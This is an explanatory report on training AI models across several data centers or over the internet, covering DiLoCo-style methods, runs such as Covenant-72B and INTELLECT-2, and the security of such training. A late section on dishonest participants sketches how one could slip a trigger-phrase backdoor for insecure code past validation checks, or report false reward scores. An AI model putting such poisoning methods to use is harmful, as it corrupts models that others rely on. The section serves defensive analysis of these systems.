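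Optical encryption works in the transmitter. It scrambles everything on a wavelength, including the addresses, and keeps sending at a constant rate even when there is no data to send, so an observer can't tell whether a training job is running. Either method adds very little delay compared with the milliseconds the signal takes to travel between sites. Microsoft already uses MACsec for ordinary cloud traffic between its data centers, though its announcements about Fairwater don't mention encryption.

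Long-distance networks often meet in colocation buildings, where many companies rent space for their equipment. A locked cage protects a tenant's machines, but its fibres may run through rooms that other companies' technicians also use. A company can reduce this risk by starting encryption inside its own data center, so that only scrambled data passes through the shared building.

### Cable cuts

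Encryption does not prevent cables from being cut, whether by accident or on purpose. Randall (2026), in *Severed fiber line causes major flight delays in Northeast*, reports that one accidental cut beside a railway in New Jersey led airlines to cancel hundreds of flights that September. The month before, vandals cut several cables in Southern California and disrupted Verizon's phone and internet services. Sharma (2026), in *Verizon suffers another outage, this time after fiber cables were cut*, says Verizon expected to finish repairs within a couple of hours.

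The cause of an outage isn't always clear. When parts of Dallas lost AT&T's internet service for hours in September 2026, a hacking group linked to Iran claimed responsibility, but AT&T blamed cable thieves, according to *Iranian hacker group claims responsibility for Dallas internet outage* (Castillo, 2026). A claim of responsibility is weak evidence on its own, since a group can gain attention by claiming to have caused an accident or an ordinary theft.

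States are a bigger concern at sea, where repairs are slow. Syria blamed sabotage for damage to its cable to Egypt in 2026 (Telecompaper, *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*). *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) describes how Britain, Norway and the US disrupted a covert Russian deep-sea exercise off Norway in spring 2026. These cases all involve general telecom infrastructure, but an AI company's cables can run beside the same roads and railways.

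How a cable cut affects training depends on the cable route and the training method. After one cut, a ring like Epoch AI's still connects every site because data can travel the other way round, but it has less capacity. Two cuts split the ring, and a synchronous job then has to stop or continue without some of its GPUs.

Methods that synchronise less often can tolerate longer interruptions. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, notes that engineers usually design long links to work 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. In a simulation of four sites, missing 2% of the exchanges, equivalent to about a week a year, made little measurable difference to training. When the sites missed 21 to 25% of the exchanges, the error rose by about 7% if the outages were short and 16% if they were long, as they usually are when a cable is cut. But the model being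 trained had only 22,000 weights, so the exact figures may not hold for a large one.

### Attacks on data centers

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. They damaged the buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or data they could still copy. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

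Ukraine struck data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex in October 2026. The first attack shut down a site in Sasovo that housed two of the company's supercomputers, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Yandex moved work to its other sites. Connectivity on its network still fell to about 70% of normal, and customers had trouble creating new cloud resources, according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026).

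The next day, drones hit the Kaluga data center, which Yandex had called its most powerful in Russia. The company said the strike had completely disabled several modules and that it could not yet say when the equipment would work again, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). On October 11, drones hit a site in Vladimir, the third of Yandex's five data centers to be struck within four days. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline* (2026) both report the Vladimir strike, but the latter relies on a Telegram channel for its claim that the site shut down entirely.

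An attacker could disrupt a cluster without hitting the building that holds the GPUs. Microsoft left out on-site generators and backup batteries for the GPUs in Atlanta because it considers the local grid reliable enough. This saves money and construction time, but damage to the power lines could stop the cluster immediately. Intruders might also be able to interfere with power or cooling through a building's control systems.

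Accidents are a more ordinary reason to have a second site. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* draws on an industry register of incidents. The number of data centers has also grown, so the doubling does not necessarily mean that each one has become more dangerous.

### One site or several

Spreading a training job across sites makes theft easier and total loss less likely. In ordinary data-parallel training, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so a thief needs to get into only one. If each of 23 sites independently had a 1% chance of a successful break-in each year, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.99^23, or about 21%. The real risk depends on how well a company guards each site, and having a single site lets it concentrate its guards and inspections.

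The same copies help after a disaster. If one of 23 equal sites burned down, the other 22 would still have the weights and about 96% of the computing power. A company with a single site could lose its entire cluster and any checkpoints it hadn't copied elsewhere.

Dividing the model across sites changes this balance. In pipeline parallelism, which GeoPipe uses, different groups of chips hold different layers of the model. If each site holds only some of the layers, a thief at one site gets only part of the model. But losing any site stops the whole job until the company can load the missing layers elsewhere.

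The sites also need to be far enough apart. Corning's preferred distance of 10 to 100 kilometres keeps training fast, but neighbouring sites may depend on the same power lines and be hit by the same attack. AWS had several separate zones in Bahrain, a country about 50 kilometres long, and the strikes damaged more than one of them. A second site 1,000 kilometres away is safer from a local disaster, and NVIDIA's test suggests that this distance can slow training by as little as 4%. Distance gives less protection against a state that can strike several cities in a week.

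## How training is made to work over slow links

Private fibre lets a company exchange full gradients between its sites at every update. The public internet is far too slow for that, as Epoch AI's estimate of 5,000 years for DeepSeek v3 shows. The calculation assumes that each machine sends its own gradient and then receives the combined one, with downloads as slow as uploads:

- One update: 2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days.
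- Number of updates: 14.8 trillion tokens of training text ÷ 63 million tokens per update ≈ 235,000.
- Whole run: 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days, or about 5,000 years.

Home downloads are usually faster than uploads, but uploading alone would still take 2,500 years. By the same formula, a home connection could synchronise a model of at most about 600 million weights in ten minutes. To cut DeepSeek v3's transmission time to 100 days, engineers would have to reduce the traffic by a factor of about 19,000. No single method saves that much, so they combine several.

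### DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, saves traffic by making exchanges rare. Engineers divide the GPUs into groups, each of which could be a whole data center or a single server. GPUs in the same group need fast links to each other, but the links between groups can be slow. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. Every group starts with an identical copy of the shared weights, *θ*.
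2. Each group takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own portion of the data. An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, guides these inner steps. The usual choice is AdamW.
3. Each group *m* subtracts its new weights from the shared ones: Δₘ = *θ* − *θ*ₘ. The result is its pseudo-gradient, a summary of everything that changed during the *H* steps.
4. The groups average their pseudo-gradients to get Δ.
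5. A second rule, the outer optimiser, uses Δ to update the shared weights.
6. Every group copies the updated weights, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two groups change it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and the average, Δ, is 0.08. Subtracting Δ from 1.00 would give 0.92, the average of the two copies. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a weight that keeps moving in one direction moves further. The optimiser keeps a running total *m* for each weight. In each round it replaces *m* with 0.9*m* + Δ, then subtracts *η*(Δ + 0.9*m*) from the weight, where *η* sets the size of the step.

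Momentum makes a clear difference. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained a model with 512 million weights both ways. Without outer momentum, its final loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.)

A pseudo-gradient is the same size as a gradient, so each exchange takes as long as before, but exchanging every *H* steps means a run of *N* steps needs only *N*/*H* exchanges. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with *H* = 500, so 64,000 training steps needed 128 exchanges. The same interval would cut DeepSeek v3's 5,000 years to about ten.

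The idea came from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data. Most earlier work had exchanged results at least every 20 steps. The 2023 experiments used much longer intervals, but their models had at most 400 million weights. Most of the experiments also started from a model already trained conventionally for 24,000 steps.

In the main experiment, eight groups reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity is another measure of prediction error, and lower is better). Ordinary training on the same amount of data, with 500 times the traffic, reached 15.30. A conventional run that used the same amount of computation to make eight times as many small updates reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut the traffic twentyfold and raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

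### Rounding the numbers

Engineers can also make each message smaller by storing its numbers less precisely. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) rounded pseudo-gradients to four bits per number. One bit gives the sign and three give the size, so each number becomes plus or minus a power of two. The receiving machines add the numbers at 32 bits to avoid further rounding errors. The researchers found no loss of quality, even in models with billions of weights.

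Going from 32 bits to four cuts the traffic eightfold. Combined with *H* = 500, that would cut traffic 4,000-fold and bring DeepSeek v3's transmission time down to about 16 months.

Rounding much further can make the model much worse. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model with two billion weights. Compared with 16 bits, rounding to four bits raised the loss by 0.09%, to two bits by 32%, and to one bit by 83%.

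### Sending only the largest changes

Most weights change very little in a round, so a group can send only the largest changes. Sarfi and colleagues' SparseLoCo method divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and picks the largest changes in each block. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model with 72 billion weights, sending 64 changes per block. Each change took two bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits can label 4,096 positions. A block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold saving.

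The group keeps what it did not send and adds it to the next round's changes. This technique, error feedback, follows a simple rule:

new leftover = 0.95 × old leftover + new change − amount sent

Small but steady changes are eventually sent. If a weight changes by 0.01 in every round and the group sends only changes above 0.03, the running total grows from 0.01 to 0.0195, 0.0285 and then 0.0371, and the group sends it in the fourth round.

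When SparseLoCo sent about 3% of the values, it reached a lower final loss by sending the largest changes (2.70) than by sending a random selection (2.98). The table compares SparseLoCo with other methods on the same model of 512 million weights, using eight groups.

| Method | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total sent per group | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 2,445 | 1.02 gigabytes | about 2,500 gigabytes | 2.69 |
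| DiLoCo, every 15 steps | 163 | 512 megabytes | 84 gigabytes | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, largest 3.12% | 163 | 17 megabytes | 2.8 gigabytes | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, largest 0.78% | 163 | 5 megabytes | 0.9 gigabytes | 2.79 |

The Streaming DiLoCo experiments suggested that leaving out values harms training much more than rounding them. Sarfi and colleagues also got poor results when they left out values in ordinary DiLoCo. They suspect that outer momentum keeps repeating the few large changes that are sent, until those changes dominate the update. SparseLoCo therefore drops outer momentum. Its leftovers do a similar job because they also carry changes forward from earlier rounds.

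Error feedback may also explain why SparseLoCo works with two bits per value when Google's version of DiLoCo did not, since the rounding errors go into the leftovers too. With one bit, SparseLoCo also failed, and its loss rose to 4.79.

One drawback is that each participant picks different positions, so a combined message would grow as it passed round a ring. In the Covenant run, participants instead uploaded their messages to cloud storage and downloaded everyone else's, so each participant's download traffic grew with the number of participants.

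Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took an average of 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so the GPUs spent about 94.5% of their time training. They say each participant's connection was limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but those limits are too low for a 70-second exchange. The compressed message for 72 billion weights is about two gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload, and downloading the messages of 19 others would take ten minutes. If the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, the times would be about 18 and 75 seconds, much closer to the reported average. In that case, each participant would have needed a connection of several gigabits per second, far more than most homes have.

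### Training while the data travel

In the original DiLoCo, the link sits idle for hundreds of steps, then every group sends a complete pseudo-gradient at once, and the GPUs wait until the exchange finishes. Streaming DiLoCo spreads this traffic out by dividing the model into fragments, usually of three layers each, and exchanging one fragment at a time. With two fragments and *H* = 100, for example, the groups might exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200, and the other at steps 150 and 250.

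Each fragment still travels once every 100 steps, so the total traffic stays the same, but the link no longer has to carry the whole model in one burst. In a model with 24 layers, this cuts the peak demand by a factor of eight.

The GPUs also keep training while a fragment is being sent. By the time the updated version comes back, the group's own weights have changed again, so the group can blend the two versions half and half. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays save little extra time.

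The researchers combined streaming, overlap and four-bit rounding to train a model with one billion weights on 250 billion tokens. This reduced traffic from 4,418 terabytes with ordinary training to 11, and both models finished with a loss of 2.45. The researchers estimate that on a link of one gigabit per second, training would take 1,097 hours with the ordinary method and 8.75 with theirs, compared with 6.75 on an infinitely fast link. The experiment used only two groups, so it provides little evidence about how the method would perform with more.

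### Going ahead without the slowest group

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every group to take part in each exchange, so one broken machine can hold up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement.

After every step, each group reports its progress to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of groups, the quorum, has reported, then allows a short grace window for others to catch up. It fetches the fragment from the groups that have reported, averages their changes, applies the outer optimiser and sends out the result. Groups that have processed more text since the last update count for more in the average. A group that has failed misses the round. When it recovers, it copies the current state from another group and rejoins.

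The syncer sets the grace window according to how much time it has to spare. Suppose a training step takes five seconds and updates may arrive two steps late, so the whole exchange can take up to ten seconds. If the quorum reports after two seconds and the transfer takes five, the syncer can use most of the remaining three to wait for more groups.

In a test with two generations of Google chips, the slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further variation in speed. When all eight groups had to report, the chips spent 84% of their time on useful work. A quorum of one increased this to 100%, but the model's average score on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4, because the syncer often used results from only one group. Adding the grace window kept the chips fully busy and raised the score to 55.3.

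The researchers also simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that one failed every 26 seconds on average. With eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. Ordinary training spent 58%, even with software that could drop the failed section and continue. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27%, which is the figure for ordinary training without that software. The real experiments used thousands of chips at most, so these percentages depend on how well the simulation represents failures.

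In another simulation, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second between eight data centers, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Google has also used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of two to five gigabits per second. Douillard points out that existing internet connections between data centers can provide this. Two gigabits per second is still 33 times a typical home upload speed, and one company ran all the groups, so this was multi-site rather than decentralised training. The same techniques could nevertheless help decentralised projects.

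### The cost of many copies

Between exchanges, each group trains on different text, so the copies of the model drift apart. Their average can then predict less well than a model whose weights stayed synchronised throughout. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on models of different sizes, using *H* = 30 and keeping the total amount of training text the same for each size. The table shows how much the final loss changed compared with ordinary data-parallel training.

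| Weights in the model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

DiLoCo with one copy beats ordinary training because outer momentum helps even when there is nothing to average, so drift is better measured against the one-copy result than against ordinary training. At 2.4 billion weights, loss was about 1.5% higher with eight copies than with one. The penalty generally shrinks as models grow, but with four copies it was about the same at 10 billion weights as at 2.4 billion. The researchers did not tune the largest model separately, which may have affected that result.

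A difference of 1% or 2% in loss can represent a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like dividing the training computation by 1.5. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate, which is a long extrapolation from eight copies, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computation as one to reach the same quality.

Tests with somewhat more groups also produced worse models. Sarfi and colleagues trained a model with 512 million weights, exchanging results every 50 steps. Going from eight to 32 groups raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.81 to 2.93, and SparseLoCo's from 2.78 to 2.88 at its best settings. Ordinary training reached 2.69. Google found that Decoupled DiLoCo worked about equally well with two to eight groups and slightly worse with 16, though its researchers expect longer training to reduce the difference.

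In the original DiLoCo paper, each extra group brought its own data and computation, so runs with more groups also did more training. That may be why the paper's results seem to contradict the previous point, improving as the number of groups rose from one to 16 and staying about as good at 64.

This drawback matters less to a company with eight large sites than to a project with thousands of volunteers. One copy of the model can occupy an entire data center, so the company needs only eight copies, however many GPUs it has. The volunteer project would have thousands of copies if each computer held its own.

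Memory is another obstacle for volunteers, because every group has to store the complete model. The AdamW optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight, so ordinary training stores three numbers per weight. DiLoCo adds the weight's last shared value and the outer momentum, which makes five. For a model the size of DeepSeek v3, at 32 bits per number, each group would need about 13.4 terabytes instead of 8.

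Much of the extra data can sit in a server's ordinary memory until the GPUs need it. Streaming DiLoCo updates one fragment at a time, so a model with 100 billion weights needs only about 20 gigabytes of GPU memory beyond the roughly 1,100 it would need anyway. In the Covenant run, the GPUs needed AdamW's averages only while training and the error-feedback leftovers only while preparing an exchange, so the software swapped them in and out of GPU memory. Even with these savings, each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-center GPUs.

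### Splitting the model across machines

Pipeline parallelism lets machines with less memory take part, because each holds only a few layers of the model. The machine with the first layers processes a batch of text and sends its results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. The last machine measures the error, and gradients then travel back through the machines. If several machines hold the same layers, they must also synchronise their weights.

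SWARM, which Ryabinin and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapted this arrangement to unreliable machines. If one machine is slow or fails, the system sends the work to another machine that holds the same layers.

In this arrangement, slow links delay training less when the model is larger. If a model represents each token as a list of *n* numbers, each machine sends *n* numbers per token to the next. A layer multiplies that list by tables of roughly *n* × *n* weights, which takes about *n*² multiplications. Doubling *n* therefore doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a larger share of their time computing. Researchers call this the square-cube law, because for a batch of *n* tokens the traffic grows with *n*² and the computation with *n*³.

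The traffic is still heavy because the machines must communicate at every training step and can't save up their results as DiLoCo does. The Covenant model represents each token with 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each. A home upload link could carry only about 460 such tokens per second. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 69 years to pass through a single chain of machines.

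The company Pluralis Research reduced this traffic with a method called Protocol Models, which restricts the activations to a limited set of patterns so that machines can send them using up to 100 times less data. That would cut the 69 years to about eight months, and running several chains in parallel could cut it further. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis used the method to train a model with eight billion weights, much smaller than DeepSeek v3.

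DiLoCo's bandwidth needs also grow more slowly than model size. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth it would need to keep GPUs busy half the time with exchanges every 100 steps. A model with 10 billion weights needed 1.4 gigabits per second, and one with 671 billion needed 4.3. The larger model had 67 times as many weights but needed only about three times the bandwidth, because each of its steps took 20 seconds instead of 0.8. Still, 4.3 gigabits per second is about 70 times a home upload speed.

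This advantage shrinks if developers use more GPUs for larger models, because the extra GPUs shorten each step. Epoch AI worked this out for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, whose machines spent about seven minutes exchanging results after every 38 minutes of training. Epoch AI assumes that developers would increase the training data and the number of GPUs along with the model. For a model *n* times as large, exchanges would then take *n* times as long, while the training time between them would shrink by a factor of *n*^0.7. If the machines could train during the exchanges, the largest model they could handle without waiting would be the one for which 38/*n*^0.7 = 7*n*, which gives *n* ≈ 2.7. If the training time stayed at 38 minutes, the limit would be more than five times the original size.

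### Reinforcement learning with distant machines

Reinforcement learning works more easily over slow links because much of the work doesn't involve gradients. Distant machines can generate the model's attempts at a problem and send them to a central cluster. The cluster does all the training, adjusting the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

An attempt is only text, and one of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in a few thousandths of a second. The updated weights are a much larger download. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so downloading it at 500 megabits per second takes about 17 minutes.

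Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets machines work with a slightly old version of the model, often two to five updates behind. If they had to wait for the newest weights, they might spend much of their time downloading. The central cluster trains on the machines' attempts as they arrive, while new weights are still travelling to the other machines. This takes some extra computation, because the cluster must run each attempt through the current model before learning from it.

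Generating the attempts takes more GPU time than learning from them, because the model produces text one token at a time and the GPUs spend much of that time reading weights from memory. In INTELLECT-2, a run with more than 800 machines, Prime Intellect increased the distant machines' share of the work further by discarding all attempts at a problem if they received the same score. Such attempts gave no indication of what to change. The distant machines used four times as much computation as the central ones.

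Each of these machines still needs enough memory to run the model, although Prime Intellect has also split a model across several machines to generate training data. Reinforcement learning also needs to start from a model that can already solve some of the problems. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights.

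## What has been trained over the internet, and how far it could grow

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It appears to be the largest training run completed over the public internet as of early December 2026.

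| Model | Date | Weights | Tokens | Total FLOP | GPUs in use at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 135 B200s or more |
| Orion-100B | 2026 (stopped after two days) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | about 105, some 60 of them from outsiders |

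### INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days with servers from 30 approved contributors. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report link speeds of 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, far above home upload speeds. When all the servers were in the US, a typical exchange took under two minutes and the GPUs spent 96% of their time computing. With servers on three continents, it took nearly eight minutes and the share fell to 83%. At one point four of the 12 servers dropped out together, and the team went back to a checkpoint.

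INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which random guessing would score 25%. Meta's first LLaMA models, which were trained on the same amount of text in ordinary clusters, scored 35.1% with 7 billion weights and 46.9% with 13 billion. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that took a similar amount of computation to train.

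Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that reinforcement learning improved their starting model, QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues point to a later benchmark comparison in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they say the cause may be unrelated to decentralisation. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

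### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI organised its run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for supplying computing power. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join without approval. At least 70 participants joined during the run, and about 17 contributed to a typical round.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above two models of similar size trained in ordinary clusters, Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6%) and LLM360's K2 (65.5%). Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B did better than K2 on hard mathematics problems (26% against 19%) but worse on school-level ones (64% against 79%). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models learned from different data, so the scores can't show exactly how training over the internet affected quality. The scores do rule out a large loss. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI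 449*, calls Covenant-72B the kind of model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much larger successor, but these don't seem to have produced a finished model yet.

### Training on single GPUs

Eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent, so very few people could take part in the Covenant run. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, argues that a network's rules can let anyone join even though few people can in practice. Macrocosmos, the company behind Orion, uses pipeline parallelism instead, so each participant needs only one GPU.

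Orion-100B tested this approach on 48 rented A100 GPUs in five US data centers and ran at about 65% of the speed of a comparable cluster. Macrocosmos stopped it after 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run gives little evidence about the quality of a finished model. Cruz also presents the approach as cheap because the 16 A100s that hold one copy of the model rent for $20 an hour, but eight B200s are cheaper for the same amount of work. By the manufacturer's ratings, they do about 3.6 times as many operations per second as the 16 A100s.

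Pluralis has gone further in using ordinary people's hardware. In an earlier run, it trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. Its 2026 model, Pluralis-8B, used 330 outside machines, with about 60 connected at a time. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that each machine needed 24 gigabytes of GPU memory and a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. For the same rated computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s.

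The project was small, however. Its GPUs had a combined rated speed of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second, roughly that of 40 H100s. Pluralis supplied at least 30% of this itself, because it kept the first and last parts of the model on its own machines. The training loss stayed close to a conventional reference run's, but the reference run covered less than half as many steps.

### Checking strangers' work

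Some participants may want rewards without doing the work, and others may want to damage the model. Prime Intellect avoided much of this problem in INTELLECT-1 by choosing its contributors, but a network open to anyone needs ways to test what contributors send.

The Covenant run used a system called Gauntlet to check participants' updates. A validator, a participant who judges the others, applies one participant's update to the shared model and measures how much it improves the model's predictions on two small samples of text, one assigned to that participant and one not. An honest update should help more with the assigned text. If it helps more with the other text, its sender may have copied someone else's work and gets a negative score.

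These tests take time, so validators run them on only some participants each round and keep a long-term ranking. They run quicker checks on everyone, such as whether a participant's copy of the model is up to date. In an earlier run that trained a model with 1.2 billion weights, described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), the validators could test five participants per round and combined the 15 best updates.

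Gauntlet also limits how much one update can affect the combined result. If four updates have a size of 1 and a fifth has a size of 100, the fifth would determine almost all of a plain average. Gauntlet rescales updates using their median size, so no participant can dominate by sending a very large one.

INTELLECT-2 needed a different test because its outside machines produced text instead of updates. Each machine recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens as it wrote. A trusted validator fed the text through the correct model and compared the fingerprints. Reading text is up to 100 times faster than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Validators can save more time by checking only a random sample, since a cheat can't know which answers they will pick.

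The fingerprints show that a machine ran the right model, but they leave other ways to cheat. Jaghouar and colleagues added a check for each of these:

- A machine could stop early to save work. An answer therefore has to reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%.
- It could write with a small, cheap model and use the large one only to produce the fingerprints. The large model would then consider many of the chosen words unlikely, and the validator looks for that pattern.
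- It could pick only easy problems. The software instead calculates each machine's problems from its address, the training step and the number of answers it has already submitted, so the validator can repeat the calculation.

Pluralis relies more on screening machines before they join. Its admission software tests each machine's hardware and connection, checks that it runs an unmodified copy of the training program, and issues a signed credential that soon expires. Other machines refuse to connect to a machine without one. To remove a bad participant, Pluralis declines to renew its credential. New machines also spend 400 steps receiving averaged weights, then another 100 training on real data, before their own weights count toward the average. This delay is mainly meant to stop outdated weights from disrupting training.

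Avraham and colleagues concede that Pluralis cannot directly confirm that a machine is doing its work after it has joined. The machine's owner controls the hardware and might find a way to alter the program after passing the check.

### What a dishonest participant could do

Simple sabotage can succeed against an unprepared system. Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-weight training run to the public in June 2025, and it collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks. The later Orion test was not open to the public.

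Gauntlet would probably catch an update that made the model worse in general. A backdoor would be harder to find. A participant could train on the assigned text but add examples that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a rare phrase appears. The update would still improve predictions of ordinary text, and a small test sample would be unlikely to contain the phrase. With 17 equal contributions, one participant supplies only about 6% of each update, but could push the model in the same direction for weeks. Someone with several sets of GPUs could supply a larger share by joining under several names.

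In reinforcement learning, the danger is that outside machines could report false scores. In INTELLECT-2, these machines ran code the model had written and reported the results. The trainer checked that scores fell within the permitted range, but that check alone would not reveal a wrong answer marked as correct. If enough machines reported such scores, the central cluster would reward the model for bad answers. The outside machines could not alter the weights directly, because Prime Intellect updated the weights on its own trusted machines.

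All three projects still rely on a trusted central party. In the Covenant network, according to Templar's *checkpoint one*, the validator with the largest financial stake normally maintains the checkpoints that newcomers download. Pluralis runs the admission system, stores the checkpoints, and does all the averaging on its own machines. This protects the model from strangers, but it also lets one company alter the model or end the run.

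### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. The largest decentralised runs were still a thousand times smaller than xAI's Grok 4. If both trends held, that gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years, around the end of 2030. Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which would be around the middle of 2031.

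Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, because developers would have to gather an enormous number of machines. It looked at two earlier networks to see how many they might get:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4.
- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could build an AI data center of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

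Epoch AI concluded from these that decentralised training runs could become 50 to 5,000 times as large, but were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

Both ceilings may be too high. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, but simulating proteins is very different from training AI, and Kryś and colleagues warn against applying its speed directly to AI. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train AI models, so the comparison is only about money. Bitcoin miners also earn a currency they can sell. A training network would have to pay GPU owners at least as much as they could earn by renting their GPUs to an AI company.

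Epoch AI also says growth could continue for three to six years before reaching these limits, but if growth continues at 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. The frontier would grow almost 100-fold in those 2.8 years. Even a network on Bitcoin's scale would then have only about a twentieth of the computation of the largest run, which strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion.

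So far, growth in 2026 has been slower than the forecast's trend. Training compute grew eightfold from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B in about 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which would only keep pace with the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but the next one would need around 10^25 FLOP to return to the earlier rate.

Epoch AI probably overestimated the speed of the Covenant network too. It estimated 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. At that speed the whole run would have taken six days, but it was already under way when Epoch AI published its forecast, and the announcement came ten weeks later. Lidin and colleagues' figures imply about 200 million tokens per 21-minute round, or 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, which is more than 4,000 times slower than the data center.

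The gap is smaller if the frontier model used for comparison is GPT-5. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, about 140 times as much as Covenant-72B. If the fourfold yearly gain on the frontier resumed, it would close that gap in about three and a half years, before the decade ends.

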